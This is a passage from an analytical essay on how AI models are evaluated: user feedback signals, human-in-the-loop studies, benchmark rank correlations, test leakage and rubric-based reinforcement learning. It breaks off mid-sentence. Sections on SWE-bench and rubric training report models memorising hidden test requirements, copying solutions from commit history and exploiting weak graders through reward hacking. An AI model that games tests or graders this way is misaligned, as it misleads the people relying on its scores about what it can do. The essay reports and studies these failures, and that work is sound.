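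The number of messages is ambiguous as well. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), users reported that 30% of conversations with follow-up messages had failed, compared with 12% of those without. Follow-ups are a warning sign, but most conversations that had them didn't fail.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how much a user's next message reveals about whether the assistant's reply dissatisfied them. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a reply, so guessing would score about the same on the study's measure, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that are correct. The best detectors scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored 26%. One small model scored 33% from the user's message alone and 32% from the assistant's reply alone, so for that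 model the user's message was hardly more informative than the reply. Some errors came from users who had changed the subject.

Ratings are a more direct measure, but few people leave them. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of the coding agent OpenHands to give one to five stars whenever the agent stopped work. Across 36,000 sessions with 15,000 people, only about 5% gave a rating. The researchers trained a model to predict the missing ratings from clues such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded code to the project. Its predictions correlated with real ratings at 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. AI judges that read the whole session did worse, at 0.14 to 0.23.

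Even a weak predictor can help if it only adjusts the real ratings:

adjusted average = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Here λ is a weight that shrinks towards zero when the predictions are poor. If λ is 0.5, the real ratings average 4.1, and the predictions average 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.8 for unrated ones, the adjusted average is 4.0. The method assumes that people who leave ratings resemble those who don't, which may not be true.

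Chen and colleagues report that the adjustment narrowed their confidence intervals by about 40%, but with a correlation of 0.29 and 20 unrated sessions for every rated one, the formula should narrow them by only about 4%. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the predictor was trained on some of the same ratings, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

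How people use an assistant's work may be better evidence than the messages they type. Cursor's "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's project after a set time. In one A/B test described by Jackson and colleagues, a new version raised the persistence of edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. It also responded 10.3% faster, so some users may have been happier with the speed than with the code. Code can also stay in a project because nobody has checked it.

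Cursor also uses finished work to build a test it can run before a release. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) explains that the company traces code its engineers accepted back to the request that produced it, then gives the same request to new models. The requests are short and often vague, as real ones are, and Cursor replaces them every few months. But a request enters the test only if an agent's work on it led to code that someone kept, so the test is likely to miss jobs that earlier agents failed completely.

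## Do these evaluations track helpfulness better than exams?

A convincing answer would need three measurements for each of, say, 20 assistants: an exam score, a score on work samples or logged requests, and an outcome for real users. Researchers could randomly assign people to assistants, have them use the assistants to appeal against parking fines, and count the successful appeals for each assistant. If the work-sample scores predicted success better than the exam scores did, the new tests would be worth their extra cost.

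Research covers only parts of this comparison. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compares models on 809 measures of behaviour in 48,540 simulated conversations, but leaves their link to users' outcomes for future work. According to *UXBench* (2026), a test with 7,400 cases from logs of real use, it is unclear whether models with better scores give people a better experience. Many users mostly chat and look things up, so they might not notice when a model improves.

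### Exam questions with a person in the middle

Experiments that add a user provide the best evidence that exams miss something. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. The main study had 650 online workers, who earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Everyone answered some questions alone and others with either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The published dataset, which includes two pilot studies, has 7,336 conversations.

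The researchers also asked each model the same questions 50 times without a user. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as in many exams, its accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from that of people using it. Letting it reply freely cut the difference to 10 points, so the exam format accounted for about half of the gap.

The model's accuracy on a question was also a poor predictor of its users' accuracy on that question. The correlation across questions was about 0.45, but it would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only by chance.

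In an exam, the model sees the whole question and is graded on its answer. Only 34% of the conversations worked like that, with the user copying the question almost exactly and submitting the model's answer. One question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500. A user who only asks how rounding works may get a perfect explanation and still pick the wrong number.

Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which a user working with GPT-4o answered a question wrong, even though GPT-4o always answered that question correctly by itself. The model gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. So most of these errors can't be explained by users ignoring a correct answer.

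The chatbots still helped. When people tried a question alone first, 54% of their wrong answers became right with AI help, while 10% of their right answers became wrong.

The gap between the models also shrank when people used them. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. GPT-4o's users were only nine points more accurate than Llama's users if they went straight to the chatbot, and five points if they tried the question themselves first. The exam ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference users would see, which matters to someone deciding whether the better model is worth a higher price. The study compared only two models, so it can't show how well exams rank assistants in general.

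### Medical advice for the public

A larger gap appeared in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which tested 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read scenarios describing a patient's symptoms and history. For each scenario, they chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the correct answers.

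The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing the level of care.

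| Group | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model mentions one while talking to the user | Relevant conditions in the user's final answer (average, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| No assigned model | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Useful information got lost both when users described the case to the model and when they drew an answer from the conversation. The models suggested a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but in only about 69% when they had to rely on what the user told them. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users' answers then included a relevant condition only half as often as the conversations did. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only about a third of them relevant,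 and users were bad at telling which ones were.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Work samples can also overestimate users' success. This happened in the experiment when the model was given the whole scenario and asked for a decision. That test is closer to a work sample than to a licensing exam, because the model has to handle the same case as the user. GDPval's requests are similarly complete, so it has the same weakness.

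Simulated users weren't a good substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it found a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and its success on a given scenario was unrelated to theirs. Chang and colleagues got better results by training a simulated user on real conversations. On new questions, this raised the correlation with real users' accuracy from about 0.4 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's own accuracy already had a correlation of 0.61 with real users' accuracy, so the simulation added little for that model.

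Both experiments used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher exam scores might not lead to better results for users. Their participants also read about symptoms instead of having them, which may have affected what they told the chatbot. The study is strong evidence that a large gap can exist, but it is of limited use for estimating the gap with current models.

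Even without a user's mistakes, an exam score may not carry over to the product people use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat windows and through their APIs, the interfaces developers use. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average in the chat windows. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The researchers couldn't confirm that each chat window and its matching API ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from different versions.

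### Do work samples rank models differently?

A work-sample test adds little to a ranking if it puts models in the same order as an exam. Researchers check this with a rank correlation. If there are n models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose an exam ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a work-sample test ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four models differ by one place, so the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 4 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The rankings are similar overall but put different models first.

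Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, or 0.68 when the two tested different kinds of skill, such as maths and coding. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks and 96 model versions, using Artificial Analysis' results from July 2026. Four of those benchmarks, including GDPval-AA, tested something like paid work, and they correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

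This agreement arises partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Suppose two tests both rank four models from 2026 above four from 2024, but order the models within each year at random. Their rank correlation would still average 0.76, but someone choosing between the 2026 models could not use their ranking on one test to predict their ranking on the other.

Zhu's data suggest that release dates explain much of the agreement, but not all of it. A single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no drop.

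Zhu also tried to predict scores on each work test from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks explained about 77% of the variation in scores, and a prediction that allowed for three kinds of ability explained 81%. The improvement disappeared with some other statistical methods, and it also appeared when predicting academic tests. These figures probably overstate how well exams alone would predict work tests, because the other 11 benchmarks always included the remaining work tests.

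The richer prediction explained 88% of the variation in GDPval-AA scores. The test is most informative about the models whose scores the prediction got wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, did worse on GDPval-AA than its other scores predicted. OpenAI's GDPval results from April 2026 also put it well behind its main rivals, so a buyer who looked only at the other benchmarks might have expected too much of its office work.

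It is less clear whether work tests measure a distinct ability. Zhu found no separate factor for them in the main statistical test. When Zhu forced the data into three factors, GDPval-AA was grouped with the other work tests and GPQA Diamond, a science exam, was not. But the work group also included a test of factual knowledge. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, grouped GDPval with coding and multi-step tasks. It also put chess puzzles in that group, and its author has little confidence that the groups will last.

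Cheaper work tests may partly substitute for GDPval. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had AI models write requests for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations and used an AI judge to grade the answers. Across ten models, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval's scores for the same occupations. They usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did. The researchers estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's, though they consider the GDPval requests better.

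### Why would one score predict so many others?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. One is that a single deep ability improves performance on everything. The other is that the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

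If the first explanation is right, a good exam will remain a fair guide to office work. If the second is right, the correlation could fall as soon as a developer concentrates on some skills and neglects others. In Epoch AI's data, the general factor accounted for about half of the variation, and a weaker pattern separated Claude models from the rest. Claude models tended to do well at operating computers and multi-step tasks but less well at maths and vision, which Epoch AI regards as slight evidence for separate skills.

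User votes can also rank models differently from exams. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle tests with their Arena ratings and found that the model with the higher puzzle score often wasn't the one people preferred.

If two tests rank models in the same order, either one is enough for ranking them, but not for showing how well a model does each kind of work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both put GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the same order, yet GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on GDPval, counting ties, and only 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone deciding whether to use it for an office report or an animation needs both scores, and an exam score can't replace either.

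### High scores and disappointed users

Work-based tests can also give high scores to models or outputs that people don't want. In programming, an automatic test can confirm that new code does what it should, but the project's maintainers may still reject it because it is hard to read or repeats existing code. According to Artificial Analysis, FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the AI company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether a maintainer would accept it. That is closer to usefulness than passing automatic tests, although accepted code can still cause trouble later.

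GPT-6.2 Astra is a recent example of a model with excellent scores and a poor reception. It led OpenAI's results on GDPval v2, took first place on GDPx, and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. It was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though it scored 70.3% in the standard harness.

The feedback thezvi collected was mostly negative. Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, reported that nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. The team found it worse at writing than its predecessor and complained that it stopped too early on large coding jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

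Others liked Astra, especially for hard technical problems. One user had spent two months on a maths project with Claude Opus 5.5 before Astra finished it. Several people found Astra most useful when another model gave it instructions and checked its work. This fits thezvi's view that Astra has trouble working out what a user wants, since the other model can do that part.

This evidence is anecdotal, and people who post about a new model in its first days aren't typical users. If the complaints are representative, they count against exams as much as against work samples, because GPT-6 Astra did well on both. OpenAI's models didn't rank highly on all the work samples, though. None was in the top 15 of Artificial Analysis' GDPval-AA table in November, although Astra had been out since September.

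GDPx also shows how much a score's meaning depends on which behaviors the tasks reward. Astra scored 37.6% on the GDPx alignment tasks, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. Both behaviors are useful, but a model can do both and still misunderstand the request. thezvi considers Astra poorly aligned despite the score.

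### What exams still do better

Besides being cheap and objective, exams can measure small differences. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 80% on all of MMLU's 15,908 questions has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The same score on GDPval's 220 public tasks, with one verdict per task, would have a standard error of 2.7 points. Reducing that to 0.3 points would take more than 15,000 tasks, each written by one expert and graded by another.

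Exams are precise only if they have many questions. GPQA Diamond has 198, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, no smaller than GDPval's. Exam scores also have other sources of error. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and argues that the overall scores contain substantial noise, which makes it hard to tell real differences from quirks of the test.

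Precision also doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. A licensing exam with a million questions would give a very precise score but still wouldn't have predicted the Oxford results. Work samples are more likely than exams to measure what matters when the user can describe the whole job and mainly wants a finished document. When the user needs help explaining the problem or deciding what to believe, neither exams nor work samples are enough.

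### Which test for which purpose?

A varied set of exams is usually the best value for ranking models in general. Work samples mostly produce a similar order but cost much more. They are most useful for finding exceptions, such as a model that is unexpectedly weak at office work, and for separating models that all score close to 100% on the exams. Comparing models released around the same time gives a fairer picture of how well the tests agree.

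An organisation choosing an assistant should try the candidates on its own work. A small law firm could collect 30 recent requests, have two assistants answer each one, and ask its lawyers to pick the better answer without knowing which assistant wrote it. If the assistants were equally good and there were no ties, a given assistant would win 20 or more of the 30 only about 5% of the time. Such a result would be better evidence for the firm than a small difference on a public leaderboard. If clients will use the assistant, the firm should also watch some of them do it, because they may leave out details that a lawyer would include. Bean and colleagues recommend the same kind of user testing before any public release of a medical assistant.

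A work-sample score is a better starting point than an exam score for forecasting effects on jobs because it estimates how often a model can do a given piece of work to a professional standard. But whether people use the model for that work depends on other factors. Wan and colleagues had an AI model play workers in hundreds of occupations and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each of their tasks. In 46.6% of occupations, the model predicted time savings of at least 25% on half or more of the tasks. With a simpler method, which rates tasks against a fixed list of AI capabilities, the figure was 68.7%.

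People hardly used Claude for 79.4% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Some may have used other assistants, and the predictions could be wrong, since they came from a model rather than timed work. But Wan and colleagues also found obstacles that a capability test would miss. Apart from the limits of any chatbot, such as being unable to lift a box, the main obstacles were privacy rules and software that the chatbot couldn't access. For instance, a model might write an excellent care plan in GDPval, but a hospital might forbid nurses to give it patients' records.

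Brand and Burnham expect AI assistants that do better on work-sample tests to be more useful in practice, but they did not measure this. They think high-scoring assistants would change jobs more than eliminate them, with professionals spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. Forecasting employment would therefore also require estimating how much planning, delegating and checking there would be, and whether lower costs would lead clients to order more work.

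## Have work-sample tests become targets for developers?

A developer can aim at a test by quoting a model's score on it at launch, or by training the model on similar tasks or on the test's own tasks. OpenAI has quoted GDPval scores at several launches, and developers buy large amounts of training data that resembles GDPval. There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has trained on GDPval itself, although anyone has been able to download 220 of its tasks since September 2025.

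### Scores as advertising

OpenAI reported GDPval scores for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Launch coverage also cited GDPval-AA, the version run by Artificial Analysis. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported its rating as 1,932, against 1,890 for Opus 4.8, which implies a 56% win rate for Fable 5 over Opus 4.8. A week later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version of the test with new judges, more turns per task and a new scale. The gap grew from 42 points to 180, which implies a 74% win rate, so the size of Fable 5's lead depended heavily on how the test was run.

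Developers who quote a score have a reason to choose between versions of a model by that score. Suppose a team has ten equally good versions, each with a true success rate of 85%. On 220 tasks with one verdict each, a score has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 3.7 points too high on average, so a team that releases the top scorer and quotes its score will overstate the model's quality, even if it never trained the model on the test tasks.

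Developers also change which tests they cite. In September, OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, after several models had scored above 80% on it. In November, Anthropic cited the Remote Labor Index for Claude Fable 5.2.

### A market in look-alike tasks

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a steady supply of tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counts more than 35 companies that sell simulated workplaces and websites for this training. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Other firms, such as Mercor, Handshake and Surge, supply lawyers, doctors and bankers who write tasks, reference answers and grading criteria.

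Kourabi and Patel note that these are the sort of experts who would help build a test like GDPval. They also credit this training for the improvements in slides and spreadsheets that developers advertise. Many of their details about who buys what are estimates, but the products are easy to find.

Snorkel AI sells its *GDPval+ off-the-shelf dataset for real-world professional tasks* for both training and evaluation. It offers thousands of tasks from more than 100 occupations. Each task has a request, reference files, a model solution and a weighted rubric, and takes a person five to ten hours on average. As in GDPval, the AI gets one request with no follow-up.

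Snorkel AI also uses GDPval+ to compare models from companies that might buy it. Snorkel AI's *Grok 4.5 Testing Results* (2026) gives Grok 4.5 a perfect rubric score on 29% of about 2,000 tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Opus 4.8. A developer that had trained on part of GDPval+ could have an advantage on the rest, and Snorkel AI doesn't report whether any of the three developers had done so. Grok ran in its maker's own harness, at the maker's request, while the other two ran in one that Snorkel AI had tuned for GDPval-style tasks. That tuning raised their scores above what they got in their own companies' harnesses, so a harness can also be fitted to a type of test.

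Training on tasks that resemble a test's tasks raises scores. Snorkel AI reports that training a small Qwen model on 1,105 GDPval+ tasks raised its pass rate on GDPval's public tasks from 31.9% to 40.7%. Mercor (2026) nearly doubled an open model's score on Mercor's own test, APEX-Agents, by training it on fewer than 1,000 tasks labelled by experts. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that such data works.

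According to Tamindir, 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks for GDPx. These start-ups know what makes professional tasks hard, but low scores on GDPx also serve as advertising for their data. A developer that buys from one of them may have trained on tasks by the same writers, in the same style, without seeing the test.

None of this shows that a particular developer bought data to raise its GDPval score, because a company that had never heard of GDPval would buy much the same tasks if it wanted a better office assistant.

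### Training on the test itself

In February 2026, OpenAI presented GDPval as a safer design than tests built from public material, because experts write its tasks privately. But these tasks can enter training data once someone publishes them, and OpenAI had published the 220 gold tasks five months earlier.

A model might also find a public task online during the test. Artificial Analysis lets models search the web and open pages in GDPval-AA but gives them no internet access in AA-Briefcase. Web access is realistic because office workers have it too, but their assignments aren't posted online.

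Ties, which count as successes in OpenAI's headline figure, rose from about 3% of GPT-5's comparisons to 21% of GPT-5.2's. It is more likely that the work had become about as good as the experts', or that graders had become readier to call a tie, than that the model had memorised the experts' deliverables. A memorised copy should tie with the original, but a grader would probably notice two identical documents, and copying can't explain why GPT-5.2 also won outright more often than GPT-5.

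OpenAI could check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on the 220 public tasks with its scores on the 1,100 it has kept private. For a model that scores about 85%, a gap of more than about five points would be unlikely to occur by chance. The public tasks might be easier, but OpenAI could check this by comparing GPT-5's scores on the two sets, because GPT-5 came out before the public tasks were published.

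### Coding tests got there first

Programming tests went through this cycle earlier. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 real open-source projects. A model gets a report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the fix. It passes if its change satisfies two sets of tests it can't see. One set comes from the original programmers' fix and fails until the problem is solved, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything that already worked. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified.

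Less than two years later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers looked at each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82, which is 59.4% of those audited and about 16% of the whole test. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%.

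The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of solving the problem. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a programmer who wrote a working function under another name would fail.

A model can pass a test like that if it has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning an unstated parameter that the hidden tests required, and correctly recalled which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number.

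OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation too. Top scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. AI agents and a human researcher found flaws in 200 of the tasks (27.4%), while five experienced developers found flaws in 249 (34.1%). In one task, the instructions specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

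These figures imply that the top model passed at least 56 flawed tasks, since it solved about 587 of the 731 and only 531 were sound by the lower count of flaws. Some of the flawed tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. On others, the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or known it.

Some models passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by copying the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its ranking of coding agents in June for this reason. After it substituted a different test, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from criticising SWE-Bench Pro, on which Codex had scored just 31 in that ranking, but Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test for a different reason.

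### Why real work was no protection

Open-source programmers publish their code, discussions and release notes so that others can use them, and AI developers train models on that material. When a test takes its tasks from these projects, the solutions were already online before the test was made, even though real tasks were supposed to be harder to game than puzzles.

Programmers also write their tests to check one particular change, often after discussing it with colleagues who know its purpose, so the tests are not designed to accept every good solution. If a colleague gave a function a different name from the one the test expects, somebody would ask them to rename it or adjust the test, but an automatic grader records a failure.

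GDPval avoids some of this. Its experts wrote their deliverables for the test and replaced confidential details, so most of the deliverables were probably never online before OpenAI published them. Its human graders can also prefer a memo structured differently from the expert's. Both advantages weaken when outsiders reuse the 220 public tasks with automated graders, which is the cheapest way to run GDPval and probably the most common.

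Testers can guard against known shortcuts. For FrontierCode 2.0, another test built on open-source projects, Artificial Analysis scans the record of what the model did and gives a zero to any attempt flagged for looking up the solution. The scan can catch a model that looks up the solution during the test, but not one that reproduces it from its training data.

### A year of turnover in one index

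Artificial Analysis combines about ten tests into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. It revised the index repeatedly in 2026, and its records show how quickly it adds and drops tests.

| Date | Version | Weight of GDPval-AA | Weight on private tests or answers | Tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | Added | – | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| June | 4.1 | 20% | 20% | IFBench |
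| September | 4.2 | 10% | 40% | GPQA Diamond |
| September | 4.3 | 10% | 45% | None without a replacement |
| October | 5.0 | Removed | 60% | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

The three tests removed in January covered general knowledge, competition maths and competition programming. VentureBeat pointed out that AI companies had long cited them in marketing materials. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* attributes the change mainly to saturation. GPT-5.2, for example, had scored about 97% on the maths test. The article adds that leaked questions, or researchers tuning their models to the tests, may have contributed to such high scores.

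GDPval-AA replaced them as a measure of paid work and by June carried more weight than any other test. Artificial Analysis had removed it by October, after nine months, but still runs it separately. The company's version history lists the removal without a reason.

In September Artificial Analysis (2026) explained its other changes to the index by saying that it was putting more weight on private test sets to make the index harder for developers to game. Removing GDPval-AA fits that policy because its tasks are public.

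But being public can't be the whole explanation, because the same revision added HLE-Diamond, which anyone can download, at a weight of 10%. HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level quiz. Fixed questions with known answers make up 35% of version 5.0, counting HLE-Diamond, the company's own test of factual knowledge and a set of physics problems. AA-Briefcase, which also asks for office documents but has private tasks, may have made GDPval-AA redundant.

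Saturation is a less convincing explanation. The leading model's rating in November implied that it would beat the model in 15th place about 69% of the time, so the test could still separate strong models from slightly weaker ones. It was less useful for separating models with similar ratings. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* shows the models in 13th to 15th place within 11 points of one another, with margins of error of at least 18 points.

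In version 5.0 of the index, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which outsiders can download and run, widened from 3 points to 12. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* attributes this to the removal of scores inflated by practice on public questions. That may be part of the reason, but the new index was also harder. One of the two widest gaps was on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. Those questions are public, so keeping questions secret can't have caused that gap.

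### Useful practice or narrow fitting?

Training on work like GDPval's isn't necessarily cheating. A trainee accountant who prepares many sets of accounts gets better at the job as well as at the final exam. Similarly, if a developer buys thousands of varied tasks from experienced professionals, the model may learn habits that would help users, such as checking its figures, reading every attachment and delivering the file it promised.

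There is some evidence that realistic practice teaches general skills. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) reports that an open model trained in one simulated company also improved on tasks outside its training environment. However, the work comes from Surge, which sells training data, and better results on other tests do not show that users benefit.

Newly written tasks can help show whether training has taught a model useful skills or only fitted it to a particular test. For example, training on purchased tasks might raise a model's score on GDPval's public tasks from 60% to 75%. Experts from the same occupations could then write new tasks of similar difficulty. If the model improves only from 60% to 64% on those, most of the original gain was specific to the public tasks. If it improves to 74%, memorisation explains very little of the original gain.

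Even then, the model might have learned the test's format more than the work. GDPval's requests are complete, so a model could learn to produce something polished at once and never ask a question. Tests with a different format would reveal this, for example by having the model search a company's messy files, revise its work after a client complains, or work in an occupation that the training data left out.

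Existing scores offer a weaker check. If one developer had fitted its models closely to GDPval, those models should score higher on it than their other results predict. Zhu could predict most of the variation in GDPval-AA scores from other benchmarks, which leaves little room for large differences of this kind. This check can't detect fitting that every developer does to the same degree, because that would raise all the scores together.

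Private tasks make training on the test much harder, but a developer can still buy similar ones. Private tasks also aren't perfectly secret. Whenever an outsider tests a model over the internet, the tasks pass through the developer's servers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer not using them.

Replacing the tasks regularly limits the damage from leaks. SemiAnalysis plans to update GDPx every three to six months, according to Tamindir, and Artificial Analysis dropped 600 published questions when it revised its test of factual knowledge. But scores on the new tasks can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones, so testers have to rerun some earlier models to see how much the difficulty has changed.

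OpenAI keeps GDPval v2 internal, which stops rival companies from training on its tasks but doesn't stop OpenAI. A high score for an OpenAI model could be good evidence that the model wasn't fitted narrowly to the test only if an outside organisation held the tasks.

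## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric?

Developers can train a model on rubrics like those Snorkel AI sells, using rubric-based reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, an automated grader scores each one against the rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This lets developers use reinforcement learning for medical advice, memos and other work that has no answer key. But training also reinforces anything that earns points by mistake.

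### From criteria to a reward

Suppose criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 if the grader decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k

For example, a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever. An imaginary rubric gives four points for telling the parent to get medical care today, and two points each for warning signs, how to take a temperature, and fluids. The model writes four answers:

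| Answer | What it covers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Get care today | 0.4 |
| B | Warning signs, temperature, fluids | 0.6 |
| C | Get care today, warning signs | 0.6 |
| D | Fluids | 0.2 |

GRPO, a common training method, compares each reward with the group average, here 0.45. Training therefore makes A and D less likely, even though A is short and correct. It makes B and C more likely and reinforces them equally, even though B leaves out the most important advice.

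### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical or science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) scoring its answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Any gap between the grader's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they applied the criteria.

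Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the newly credited criteria are worth 50 points and all three members reject criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
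|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates cover only new credit, so 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the final score was false. The rate probably rises as a model runs out of real improvements, since errors then make up more of the new credit. The medical model trained with the weak grader did improve at first. Its score on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, rose from 21% to 29% and then slipped to 28%. The model trained with the strong grader reached 32%.

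The two graders looked fairly similar before training, with macro-F1 scores against medical experts' marks of 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 80.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. Training made this small difference matter much more, because the model learned to write the kinds of answers that the weaker grader wrongly passed. A grader good enough to compare finished models may therefore not be good enough to train one. GPT-OSS-120B also matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes, although all three members would have had to make the same mistake.

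Mahmoud and colleagues had AI models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of error:

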